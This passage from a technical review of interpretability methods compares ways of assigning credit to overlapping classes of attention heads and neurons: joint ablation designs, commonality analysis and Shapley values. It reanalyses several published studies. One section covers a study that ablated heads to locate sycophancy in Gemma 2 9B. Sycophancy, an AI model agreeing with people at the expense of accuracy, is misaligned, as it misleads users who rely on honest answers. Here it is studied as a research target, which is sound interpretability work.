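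Finally, the other class remains intact and may compensate, which is why A's exclusion effect in the example is 2 points while its added effect is 7. In a chain, the exclusion effect is larger, because ablating the exclusive part of A breaks the behaviour while B is intact but does no further damage once B is gone. Reporting both effects therefore shows more about how the classes are related than reporting either one.

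*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the difference can be. The study trained a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Given two labelled handwritten characters, the model had to label a third character of the same kind as one of them, and it was right 99.99% of the time. Ablating any single second-layer head had almost no effect, except for the strongest induction head, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. The study also ablated every second-layer head but one. With only the strongest head left, the model still reached 98% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

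The first test measures the loss when a head is removed and all the others are intact. The second measures what the head adds when the others in its layer are gone. The strongest head is nearly dispensable by the first test because the seven weaker heads together can do almost the whole task without it. The second test shows that it can also do almost the whole task without them. Singh and colleagues describe the heads' contributions as additive and warn against relying only on ablations that remove a head from an otherwise intact model. Because accuracy is so close to its ceiling, additive contributions would look as if the heads were backing each other up.

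Keeping only one head on is feasible in a model this small, but in a large language model, ablating a thousand other heads would destroy much more than the behaviour under study. It is more practical to ablate the whole class and then restore one member at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact.

### Induction heads and the heads around them

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablated induction heads, a larger group of heads around them, and both together. Wang first used the model's weights to estimate which heads can read what other heads write, then divided the heads into closely connected communities. In GPT-2, one community of 30 heads contains the five heads with the strongest induction pattern. Wang measured how much better the model predicts a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appears. The table shows the percentage of this gain lost under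 mean ablation, with the interaction calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Induction heads in the community | Rest of the community | Whole community | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 |

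Wang also tested a sixth model, GPT-Neo 125M, but treats the result as a caveat because removing random sets of the same size eliminated 63.5% of the model's gain.

The negative interactions are weak evidence of a chain. A model that no longer benefits from the repetition has lost 100% of the gain, but the separate losses in GPT-2 add up to 133.7%. This floor therefore accounts for at least 33.7 of the 39 points of negative interaction. In the two Pythia models, ablating the rest of the community already removes more than 90% of the gain, so ablating the induction heads as well can add little to the loss.

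GPT-2 medium is more informative. Its separate losses add up to only 80.1%, but the joint loss is 93.4%, which points to some backup between the induction heads and the rest of the community. The positive interaction in GPT-2 large is harder to interpret. A loss above 100% means the model predicts the second copy worse than the first, and ablating this community, a quarter of the model's heads, also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.

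The clearest sign of backup appears within the rest of GPT-2's community. One of its 25 heads attends to the previous token, and according to the map it is the best placed to supply the induction heads with the information they use to find a match. Ablating it alone removed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the other 24 removed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 removed 72.9%, 57.5 points more than the sum but well short of the floor. The figure for the 24 heads is imprecise, since one of five matched random sets removed 36.1%, but even a loss that large would leave most of the excess unexplained. A plausible reading is that the previous-token head and some of the 24 supply the induction heads with the same information, so the model can lose either source but not both. If so, the two sources would be a backup pair that forms the first link of a chain.

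Wang writes that the whole community "destroys far more than its parts sum to". This is true if the parts are the five induction heads, the previous-token head and the other 24 heads, whose separate losses total 76.2%, but not if they are the five induction heads and the remaining 25. Wang's design also omits two of the eight combinations of the first three sets: the induction heads with the previous-token head, and the induction heads with the other 24. Without them, one cannot tell how much the induction heads depend on the previous-token head and how much on the other 24.

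### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Joint designs can also combine heads with neurons. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied repetition neurons, which become more active when generated text starts to repeat itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples, then had it decide whether short sequences followed a pattern (such as XHXH) or not (such as ZEWF). They ablated 250 repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers, the top 3% of induction heads, or both, and measured recall, the percentage of patterned sequences the model labelled correctly.

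Across five tasks, ablating the neurons lowered recall by 38 to 68 points, and ablating the heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Ablating both lowered it by more than 90% in three tasks, while ablating random neurons and heads had almost no effect. Doan and colleagues infer a cascade in which the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons.

The joint losses do not establish this. In four of the five tasks, the separate losses add up to more than 100 points, so the joint loss had to be less than their sum. In a strict cascade, ablating both links should do no more damage than ablating the more damaging one alone, which caused a loss of at most 77 points. Joint losses above 90% suggest that each set contributes something without the other. If the intact model recognises nearly every pattern, and each ablation makes it fail on an independent selection of sequences, the expected joint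 losses are between 71 and 92 points, not far from the reported results. Ablating the induction heads and checking whether the repetition neurons become less active would test the cascade more directly.

Some of the lost recall may also come from a shift towards answering "no pattern", which would make the model miss more patterns even if it could still detect some of them. Ablating the induction heads raised recall on sequences without a pattern by 3 to 38 points.

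### Heads and neurons in medical models

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) measured the margin between the logit of the right option and that of the strongest wrong one on medical questions. A floor is less of a concern here because this margin can fall below zero. For each of six medical models, they selected MLP neurons that support the margin and ablated them with and without a set of attention heads.

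In AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads lowered the margin by 5.557, and ablating the neurons lowered it by 2.071. Ablating both lowered it by 5.822, less than the 7.628 obtained by adding the two separate effects. Once the heads were ablated, also ablating the neurons lowered the margin by only another 0.265. In another experiment on the same model, a drop of 3.198 was 11.6% of the intact margin, which implies an intact margin of about 27.6, so ablating both classes left most of the margin in place.

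The heads and neurons seem to work in sequence rather than as backups for each other, although Shreyas and colleagues call this result redundancy. If the neurons could replace the heads, removing the neurons would have a larger effect after the heads were gone, but here it had a much smaller one. The neurons may process information that the heads supply, or the other way round. The interactions in the other five models were small, between −0.36 and +0.25. All six are single measurements with no estimate of error, so even the AlphaMed result needs replication.

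### Head pairs in a study of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to play someone who agrees with others for the sake of harmony, and ablated heads separately and in pairs. They measured the effect using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how much the model's next-token prediction changes.

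For three pairs, the joint divergence was 1.43 to 1.74 times the sum of the separate divergences. The pair with the highest ratio had a joint divergence of 0.032 and a sum of 0.018. For three other pairs, the joint divergence was 0.16 to 0.28 times the sum. Jain and colleagues call the first group synergistic and the second strongly redundant, and they describe the heads responsible for the redundancy as backups for each other. But if those heads worked like the backup circuit, removing both should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, not less.

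Both groups have a simpler explanation. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two heads make separate contributions to the logits, and ablating either one gives the same divergence. If both ablations shift the logits in the same direction, ablating the heads together doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, making it twice the sum of the separate divergences. If the shifts are opposite, they cancel, and the joint divergence is close to zero. Other cases give ratios in between, and 2 is still the maximum when the two separate divergences differ. All six ratios are within this range, so they are compatible with heads that neither back each other up nor depend on each other.

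Cancellation would also explain why, in all three "redundant" pairs, ablating both heads changed the predictions less than ablating the more influential head alone. Larger groups show similar irregularities. Jointly ablating the six heads that the researchers considered most important gave a divergence of 0.006, while their separate divergences summed to 0.032. Adding four more heads raised the joint divergence about twelve times, to 0.070, and the sum to 0.072, which almost eliminated the apparent redundancy. Distinguishing backup from cancellation would require a signed measure, such as the difference between the logits of an agreeing and a disagreeing answer.

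## Splitting credit into unique and common parts with commonality analysis

A similar problem occurs in regression, where two correlated predictors can explain much of the same variation in an outcome. Commonality analysis splits the explained variation into parts unique to each predictor and parts common to two or more. It could be useful for attention heads because it works with the scores themselves, so it can handle correlated scores even when the classes share few members.

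Commonality analysis dates from the 1960s. Newton and Spurrell (1967) called the parts "elements" in *A Development of Multiple Regression for the Analysis of Routine Data*, and the same year they applied them to two industrial studies in *Examples of the Use of Elements for Clarifying Regression Analyses*. Mood and Mayeske developed the approach at about the same time, in research on American schools. Seibold and McPhee argued for it in 1979, writing that to know the relative importance of predictors, a researcher must find out how much variance the predictors share with the outcome "singly and in all combinations" (quoted in Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012, *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*).

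### The formulas for two and three predictors

R² is the proportion of an outcome's variance that a regression explains. Let R²(1) and R²(2) be the values for two predictors used separately, and R²(12) the value when the regression includes both. The unique parts U and the common part C are

U(1) = R²(12) − R²(2)

U(2) = R²(12) − R²(1)

C(12) = R²(1) + R²(2) − R²(12)

and they add up to R²(12).

Suppose that a researcher ablates each head of a model separately and finds that the damage has a correlation of 0.5 with the induction score and 0.6 with the FV score. The two scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Separately, they explain 0.25 and 0.36 of the variance, which are the squares of their correlations with the damage. Together they explain

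R²(12) = (0.5² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.413

The part unique to the induction score is 0.413 − 0.36 = 0.053, and the part unique to the FV score is 0.163. The common part is 0.197, so nearly half of the explained variance could be credited to either score.

Without a separate common part, each predictor's credit depends on which one enters the regression first. Wolfle (1982), in *Decomposing the Coefficient of Determination in Multiple Regression*, gives the example of predicting a son's education from his father's education and occupation, which together explain 31% of the variance. The father's education explains 27% if it enters first and 8% if second. Commonality analysis classifies 8% as unique to the father's education, 4% as unique to his occupation and 19% as common to both.

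With three predictors there are seven parts, calculated from seven regressions. The formulas for one part of each type are

U(1) = R²(123) − R²(23)

C(12) = R²(13) + R²(23) − R²(3) − R²(123)

C(123) = R²(1) + R²(2) + R²(3) − R²(12) − R²(13) − R²(23) + R²(123)

Battcock and Schutz (2021), in *Emotion and expertise*, give an example with real data. They asked 30 trained musicians how positive the emotion sounded in 48 excerpts from Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. The predictors were attack rate (notes per second), mode (major or minor) and pitch height, which together explained 0.833 of the variance in the ratings.

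| Part | Contribution to R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to attack rate | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.158 |
| Unique to mode | 0.324 | 0.257 to 0.427 |
| Unique to pitch height | 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.032 |
| Common to attack rate and mode | 0.335 | 0.275 to 0.342 |
| Common to attack rate and pitch height | −0.018 | −0.020 to −0.010 |
| Common to mode and pitch height | 0.068 | 0.051 to 0.077 |
| Common to all three | −0.025 | −0.026 to −0.021 |

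The four parts that involve attack rate add up to 0.416, the proportion of variance it would explain as the only predictor. Only 0.123 is unique to attack rate. Most of the rest is common to attack rate and mode, because the faster pieces tend to be in major keys.

With k predictors, there are 2^k − 1 parts. Five predictors produce 31 parts, 26 of them common, and ten produce 1,023. Capraro and Capraro (2001), in *Commonality Analysis*, pass on a recommendation to use no more than four predictors, and to group similar ones if there are more. A comparison of two or three classes of heads is within that limit.

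### Negative common parts and suppression

A common part can be negative, unlike a variance. Suppose the first predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the second has none, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The first predictor alone explains 0.25 of the variance, and both together explain 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. The unique parts are 0.333 for the first predictor and 0.083 for the second, and the common part is 0.25 + 0 − 0.333 = −0.083.

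A predictor that is useless alone can still improve a regression by correcting another predictor, an effect known as suppression. For example, a head might have a high attention score either because it copies useful tokens or because it attends strongly to everything. If attending strongly to everything does not affect the behaviour, a measure of it will not predict ablation damage alone. But including this measure lets the regression subtract the irrelevant part of the attention score, and the remainder predicts the damage better.

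Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, distinguish three forms of suppression from ordinary redundancy. In their examples, the first predictor correlates at 0.44 with the outcome and 0.60 with the second predictor. The table shows the effect of changing the second predictor's correlation with the outcome. Each coefficient is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed. The common parts are calculated from the correlations.

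| Second predictor's correlation with the outcome | Type | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Redundancy | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| 0.10 | Negative suppression | 0.59 | −0.26 | −0.032 |
| 0.00 | Classical suppression | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.109 |
| −0.20 | Reciprocal suppression | 0.88 | −0.73 | −0.296 |

*Using commonality analysis in multiple regressions* (Ray‐Mukherjee, Nimon and colleagues, 2014) recommends the method partly because it shows where suppression occurs and how large it is. A negative common part is a sign of suppression, but a positive one does not rule it out, because the common part is a net figure in which redundancy can outweigh suppression. If the second predictor's correlation with the outcome were 0.20, its coefficient would be −0.10, which is still negative suppression, but the common part would be +0.034.

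Researchers disagree about how to interpret negative values. Capraro and Capraro cite Frederick, who recommended treating them as zero, and Beaton, who took them as a sign that the predictors work better together. In Capraro and Capraro's own study of 287 schoolchildren, three attitudes to mathematics explained 0.242 of the variance in a combined score for geometry and spatial skills, and the part common to all three was −0.011. They treated this as zero. But the other six parts add up to 0.253, so if the seventh is zero, the parts no longer add up to the R² of 0.242. Beaton's interpretation avoids this problem and fits how suppression works.

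### A study of food and the visual cortex

The method has been used more to study brains than language models. In *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 women while they looked at 96 pictures of food, to test whether visual areas represent a food's perceived calorie content separately from its perceived healthiness. The two are hard to separate because pairs of foods that differ in one usually differ in the other (a correlation of 0.87).

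For each pair of pictures, the researchers measured how different the brain's responses were, then predicted these differences from the pictures' visual features, perceived calories and perceived healthiness. In the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, the full regression explained 2.23% of the variance. Visual features uniquely explained 1.86%, calories 0.15% and healthiness 0.22%, and the part common to all three was 0.04%. The researchers also shuffled the picture labels 1,000 times to see what chance would produce. The unique visual part and the three-way common part passed this test, but the unique parts for calories and healthiness did not.

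Marrazzo and colleagues conclude that the effects of calories and healthiness are largely shared. The sizes of the parts do not support this, because the common part that passed the test is smaller than either of the unique parts that failed. The other three common parts must add up to about −0.04%, so the four common parts nearly cancel out.

The unique parts are also hard to interpret because they can't be negative, so noise always makes them larger. After the researchers controlled for healthiness, the correlation between perceived calories and brain responses averaged −0.007, with a standard error of 0.008. With 25 participants, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.04, and correlations that vary this much around zero have an average square of about 0.16%. The unique part for calories is almost exactly this size, so it could be entirely noise.

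The correlation itself, which was 0.028 before controlling for healthiness, is better evidence against a separate calorie signal. Healthiness still had a correlation of 0.024 after controlling for calories, but Marrazzo and colleagues decided not to treat this as a separate signal because the two ratings are so similar.

### Heads as rows in a regression

No published study appears to have applied commonality analysis to classes of heads or neurons, so the two designs described here are proposals.

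In the simpler design, each head is one row of data. The outcome is the loss from ablating that head alone, and the predictors are the head's scores, as in the example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.6. The design needs no cut-offs, so heads that narrowly miss a class still count. It also shows whether one score predicts which heads matter after controlling for the other, even if different heads score highest on each.

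The results depend on which heads the researcher includes. Suppose that classes A and B have twenty heads each and share three, in a model with 1,024 heads. Ablating any member of B causes the same loss, and ablating any other head causes none. With membership of A and membership of B as the predictors, B explains all the variance, and the common part is 0.018. If the researcher leaves out the heads that belong to neither class, the common part rises to 0.72. Among the remaining 37 heads, all those outside A belong to B, so membership of A predicts fairly well which heads have no effect. R² is based on squared correlations, so it does not distinguish this negative correlation from the positive one that would arise if A's members mattered. The unique part for A is zero in both cases, so here it is a better guide to whether A matters than the common part is.

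Keeping all the heads also has a drawback. Many heads score low on both induction and FV scores, so Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on the correlation between the two over the full set. A researcher could report results for several sets of heads, such as all heads and the top 10% on either score, and check whether the conclusions change.

The researcher measures causal effects by ablating each head but only observes the predictors, so a score may predict ablation effects because both depend on something else, such as the head's layer. R² measures how well the scores predict differences between heads' effects, not how large those effects are. Making every effect ten times smaller would leave R² unchanged, so a score could explain most of the variance in effects that are too small to matter.

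Ablating one head at a time also misses backup between heads. If two heads can replace each other, ablating either one alone would not raise the loss, so a regression on these losses would give no credit to the scores that identify the two heads, even though the model needs one of them.

Noise in the scores can create a false difference between them. Suppose two scores measure the same property, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the ablation effect. Noise makes up 10% of the variance of the first score and 40% of the variance of the second. The expected unique parts are 0.113 and 0.005, and the common part is 0.211. The first score is only more precise, but its larger unique part makes it seem to contain important information that the second lacks. Marrazzo and colleagues checked the reliability of their ratings by comparing random halves of their participants. For heads, a researcher could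 compare scores calculated from random halves of the prompts.

### Random ablations as rows

The second design can detect effects that need several heads. Each row is an ablation of a random set of heads, and the outcome is the loss. The predictors are the numbers of heads removed from each of the three regions: those only in A, those only in B and those in both. Writing these numbers as n(a), n(b) and n(s), the simplest regression is

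loss = c₀ + c(a)·n(a) + c(b)·n(b) + c(s)·n(s)

where each coefficient estimates the loss per head removed from that region. Products such as n(a)·n(b) can be added to estimate interactions.

If the researcher removes each head independently, the three counts are uncorrelated apart from sampling error. The common parts are then close to zero, and the shared members get a unique part of their own. This does not happen if the predictors are the numbers removed from the whole classes, because removing a shared head increases both. When every head has the same chance of removal, the correlation between those two numbers is

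correlation = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

For classes of twenty it is 0.15 with three shared heads and 0.5 with ten.

Even with region counts, the variance explained is a poor measure of importance. If classes A and B have twenty heads each and share three, the number of shared heads removed can vary only from 0 to 3, while the number removed from the exclusive part of B can vary from 0 to 17. If all the heads matter equally, the exclusive part explains almost six times as much variance (17/3). Changing how often the researcher removes heads from each region would also change the variance explained, even with the same model.

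Wolfle preferred regression coefficients to any division of explained variance, arguing that such a division is not unique and therefore not meaningful. That advice suits this design because the coefficients estimate the loss per head and, if the effects are additive, do not depend on how much the counts vary. They are still averages over a region, so if one of the three shared heads produces the whole effect, each will get a third of the credit. Removing only a few heads at a time helps keep the model's performance above its floor, but a backup contribution will appear only if some of the random sets include all the heads that can provide it.

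### The common part of ablation effects

The same subtraction works on ablation effects without a regression. In the invented example with three regions, the unique parts equal the added effects, 7 points for A and 17 for B. The common part is 12 + 22 − 29 = 5 points.

It is tempting to credit the common part to the shared members, but ablating those alone causes a loss of 8 points. The two figures differ because the exclusive parts of A and B have an interaction of 3 points once the shared members are gone. The subtraction removes this interaction from the loss due to the shared members:

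common part = v(s) − interaction between a and b once s is ablated = 8 − 3 = 5

Two classes can therefore have a common part without sharing any members. In this case v(s) is zero, and the common part is the interaction with its sign reversed. In Wang's results for GPT-2, the interaction of −39.0 points between the five induction heads and the rest of their community gives a common part of 39.0 points. These two sets have no heads in common, and most of the 39 points come from the floor on performance, although Wang writes that the parts "overlap heavily" in this model and three others.

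For a backup circuit worth 30 points, the formulas assign 30 points to each class as unique and −30 as common. The negative sign can be confusing because backup components seem to be what "common" should describe. A chain worth 30 points instead has unique parts of zero and a common part of 30.

In regression, by contrast, two predictors that can replace each other have a large positive common part. Regression starts with no predictors, and R² increases as the researcher adds them, while ablation starts with a complete model and removes components. A closer equivalent to regression is to ablate both classes, then measure how much performance returns when each is restored. In the example, restoring all of A leaves only the exclusive part of B ablated, so the loss falls by 19 points, from 29 to 10. Restoring B recovers 27 points, and restoring both recovers all 29.

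| Starting point | Unique to A | Unique to B | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, then ablate classes | 7 | 17 | 5 |
| Both classes ablated, then restore them | 2 | 10 | 17 |

The unique parts in the second row are the exclusion effects. The ranking of A and B is the same in both rows, but the common part is more than three times as large in the second. A researcher who reports a common part should therefore state the starting point. Neither calculation divides the common part between the classes, and dividing it equally would require a further assumption.

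## Dividing credit among heads and classes with Shapley values

Commonality analysis leaves the common part undivided, and the Shapley value is a rule for dividing it. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together and must share it. In a language model, the players are heads, neurons or sets of them, and the payoff is the performance the model loses when a researcher ablates them all.

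### An average over all orders

Imagine removing the components one at a time until none is left, and recording how much more performance the model loses at each step. The loss at a component's step depends on what has already gone, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P and i together) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders

where n is the number of components and P is the set removed before component i.

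In the invented example, a and b are the exclusive parts of the two classes, and s contains their shared members. Ablating all three regions lowers performance by 29 points. The table shows how much each region adds to that drop in each of the six possible ablation orders.

| Order of removal | Added by a | Added by b | Added by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, s | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| a, s, b | 2 | 17 | 10 |
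| b, a, s | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| b, s, a | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| s, a, b | 4 | 17 | 8 |
| s, b, a | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 14 | 10 |

Starting with everything ablated and restoring the regions gives the same averages, because each order of restoration is one of these orders reversed. The common part, by contrast, changed from 5 to 17 points when the starting point changed.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies all four axioms set out by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. A component that never changes the loss, whatever else is missing, gets nothing. Two components that always change it by the same amount get equal shares. If researchers add two performance measures together, each component's share of the total is the sum of its shares on the two. The shares of all the components add up to the whole loss.

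*Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) notes that, under the last condition, if removing all the units of a layer raises the model's loss, at least one of them must get a non-zero share. This is useful in practice because gradient-based methods can miss every unit responsible.

### Leave-one-out losses

Most ablation studies remove one component at a time from an intact model. Researchers call the resulting losses leave-one-out values, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offer a proof that they are not Shapley values. In terms of removal, a component comes first in one out of every n orders, and its contribution there is its leave-one-out value. The formula therefore splits into two terms:

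φ(i) = (1/n) × leave-one-out value + (1/n!) × sum of contributions in all other orders

The proof's conclusion that the two measures must differ whenever the second term is not zero is too strong. If three heads are each worth 10 points whatever happens to the others, their leave-one-out values and Shapley values are all 10. In general, the two measures agree for a component only if its average contribution in the later positions equals its contribution in the first.

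Leave-one-out values can be Shapley values only if they add up to the joint loss. For the three regions they are 2, 10 and 8 points, which add up to 20 rather than the joint loss of 29, so they cannot be Shapley values.

The difference between Shapley values and leave-one-out values matters most when components can substitute for each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two representations that play the same critical role in a model that needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both get a leave-one-out value of zero, although both matter. If the behaviour is worth 30 points, each has a Shapley value of 15.

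### Estimation by sampling orders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the loss for all 2ⁿ combinations of n components. Three regions have eight combinations, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore sample random orders in which to ablate the components. Each order requires n ablated versions of the model and gives one contribution for each component. With m sampled orders, the standard error of a component's share is the standard deviation of its contributions divided by √m.

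Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and each head's contribution has a standard deviation of 2 points across orders. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes 400 orders, or about 410,000 ablated models. Testing each model on 1,000 prompts takes 410 million forward passes.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) introduced two shortcuts. The first, truncation, abandons an order once performance falls below a threshold and counts all later contributions as zero. The second treats the search for the most important components as a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on each component's share and samples only components that the bounds can't yet place inside or outside the top k. In an image classifier with 2,976 filters (the counterparts of neurons in such networks), plain sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit version took fewer than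 10,000 for most filters, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the original. Truncation reduced the work by roughly another factor of ten. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling and bandit scheme.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, adapted the approach to attention heads. They stop removing heads in each order once fewer than half remain, whatever the performance. This saves time and keeps the model closer to its normal state, but the estimates then describe a head's effect while most of the model is present, and they no longer have to add up to the total.

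Their confidence bound also shows how many samples a small share needs. After t samples with standard deviation σ, the bound on the error is

σ √(2 log(3/δ) / t) + 3R log(3/δ) / t

with R = 1 and δ = 0.1. The second term alone is about 10.2/t, so even if a head's contribution never varied, the bound would stay above 1 percentage point until about 1,020 samples. In the English version of their classification task, an average head is worth about 0.35 points if the model without heads merely guesses among the three labels. Separating such a head from zero would take at least 2,900 samples.

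### Lesions, neurons and attention heads

Neuroscientists used the method on networks before machine learning researchers did. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) calls it multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The paper applies it to a model of the neural circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and to experiments that deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

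Because biologists can't run thousands of lesion experiments, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) trained a regression model to predict the missing results in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. They reanalysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm that moves towards attractive chemicals. The experiments covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs. On held-out combinations, the regression explained 65% to 80% of the variance. One pair, called ASE, had the largest share of the credit for all four chemicals. Another, ASH, had a negative share, so on average the worms found the chemicals better without it. Later experiments linked ASH to avoiding toxins, which fits this result.

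Ghorbani and Zou scaled the method up to 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. They ablated a filter by replacing its output with its mean. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect.

They also had to deal with overlap when looking for filters specific to one kind of image, such as zebras. They first excluded the top 20% of filters for overall accuracy, about 3,400, and then ranked the rest by their contribution to recognising zebras. Removing the top 40 of those severely damaged recognition of the chosen category but had little effect on overall accuracy. This does not show that the excluded filters matter less for zebras, because the cut-off was generous and based on overall accuracy.

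Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples of two tasks. They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 512 examples per language. They then removed every head whose Shapley value was negative with high confidence. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed four to nine heads, and accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

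The largest gain was on the other task, labelling parts of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend on the Shapley values. In the sentence task, the largest gain was also in Chinese, and a ranking based on gradients, which takes less computation, gave the same accuracy, 77.2%.

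*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024), the grammar study that followed, examined overlap between classes of heads indirectly. Fekete and Bjerva studied two older English models, BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, and computed every head's share for each of 67 grammatical constructions. They then grouped the constructions into ten clusters by the similarity of these shares. Six clusters largely matched across the two models. To test the clusters, they removed the top ten heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six BERT clusters they tested, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it, which happened in only two of 125 random clusters. In the other three, the top ten heads were apparently too few, or mattered about as much for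 constructions outside the cluster.

More recent work has applied the method to larger models and to smaller sets of players. In *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, Dixit and colleagues (2025) analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers contain alternative MLP blocks called experts. The model has 256 experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. They gave each expert a share of every part of the output instead of a single number.

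*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) avoids sampling by treating only three parts of each head as players, its query, key and value. A head sets its attention by comparing a query from the current token with keys from the available tokens, and then averages those tokens' values. For each of the eight possible subsets of the three parts, the researchers took the parts in the subset from a clean prompt and the rest from a corrupted one. In the indirect object task, most of the contribution of heads that output the answer came from the query, while for heads that route information to them, most came from the key. The quantity being divided is how far the head's output points towards the right answer, so the shares do not measure how much the model's performance depends on each part.

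Some Shapley values for heads explain the output of a separate classifier rather than the model's behaviour. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trained a classifier to predict from head scores whether a model's answer was right, then divided the classifier's prediction among the heads. A head with a large share helps predict whether the answer is right, but ablating it might have no effect on the answer.

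### Overlapping classes as players

Shapley values require players that can join or leave a game independently, which overlapping classes cannot do. If a researcher ablates class A and keeps an overlapping class B intact, the shared members would have to be ablated and intact at once. The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to treat these members, and the credit each class receives depends on how the researcher treats them.

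| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Regions as players, shared members listed separately (10) | 5 | 14 |
| Regions as players, shared members counted in full for both classes | 15 | 24 |
| Regions as players, shared members halved | 10 | 19 |
| Classes as players, starting from the intact model | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Classes as players, starting with both ablated | 10.5 | 18.5 |

Counting the shared members in full for both classes gives 39 points, but the model can lose only 29. Computing a Shapley value for every head and then summing over each class causes this double counting. Giving each class half of the shared members' 10 points brings the sum back to 29.

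Treating the two classes as players also gives the right total, but the shares again depend on the starting point. If the researcher starts from the intact model, ablating the first class also removes the shared members. If both classes start out ablated, restoring the first class also brings back the shared members. Because the classes overlap, restoring them is not the reverse of ablating them, as it would be with separate players, so the shares differ by a point.

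Using the regions as players is the best default. It needs the same eight runs as the full factorial design, makes clear which components are ablated, and shows how much of a class's total comes from members it has in common with another class. For A, that is 10 of the 15 points. Whether those 10 points support a claim about A depends on what the shared members do, which can't be determined by any method of dividing credit.

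### Half of the common part

For two classes treated as players, the Shapley value has a simple connection to commonality analysis. Class A goes first in one order and second in the other, so

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) + v(A and B together) − v(B)]

The last two terms give the part unique to A, U(A), and v(A) is that part plus the common part C. The formula therefore becomes

φ(A) = U(A) + C/2

In the example, A gets 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 points and B gets 17 + 2.5 = 19.5.

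The same holds for regression. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980 measuring a predictor's importance as its gain in R², averaged over all orders in which the predictors could enter. This is the Shapley value with explained variance as the payoff. In the hypothetical regression on two head scores, the induction score gets 0.152 and the FV score gets 0.262. With more predictors, the method divides each common part equally among the predictors it involves. For the ratings of Bach's music, it gives 0.517 to mode, 0.273 to attack rate and 0.042 to pitch height.

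A formula can sometimes replace the sampling. *Defining and Evaluating Microbial Contributions to Metabolite Variation in Microbiome-Metabolome Association Studies* used one to calculate how much each of ten microbial species contributed to the variance of 52 substances. The results matched Shapley values estimated from 15,000 orderings of the species.

Equal division of variance can credit a class of heads merely for its correlation with another class. In the earlier regression on 37 heads, where only members of B had any effect, the common part was 0.72 and the part unique to A was zero. A Shapley division gives A half the common part, 0.36, although ablating the heads that belong only to A does nothing. Computing Shapley values from ablations, with regions as players, avoids this problem because a region that never changes the loss always gets zero.

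### Groups of players

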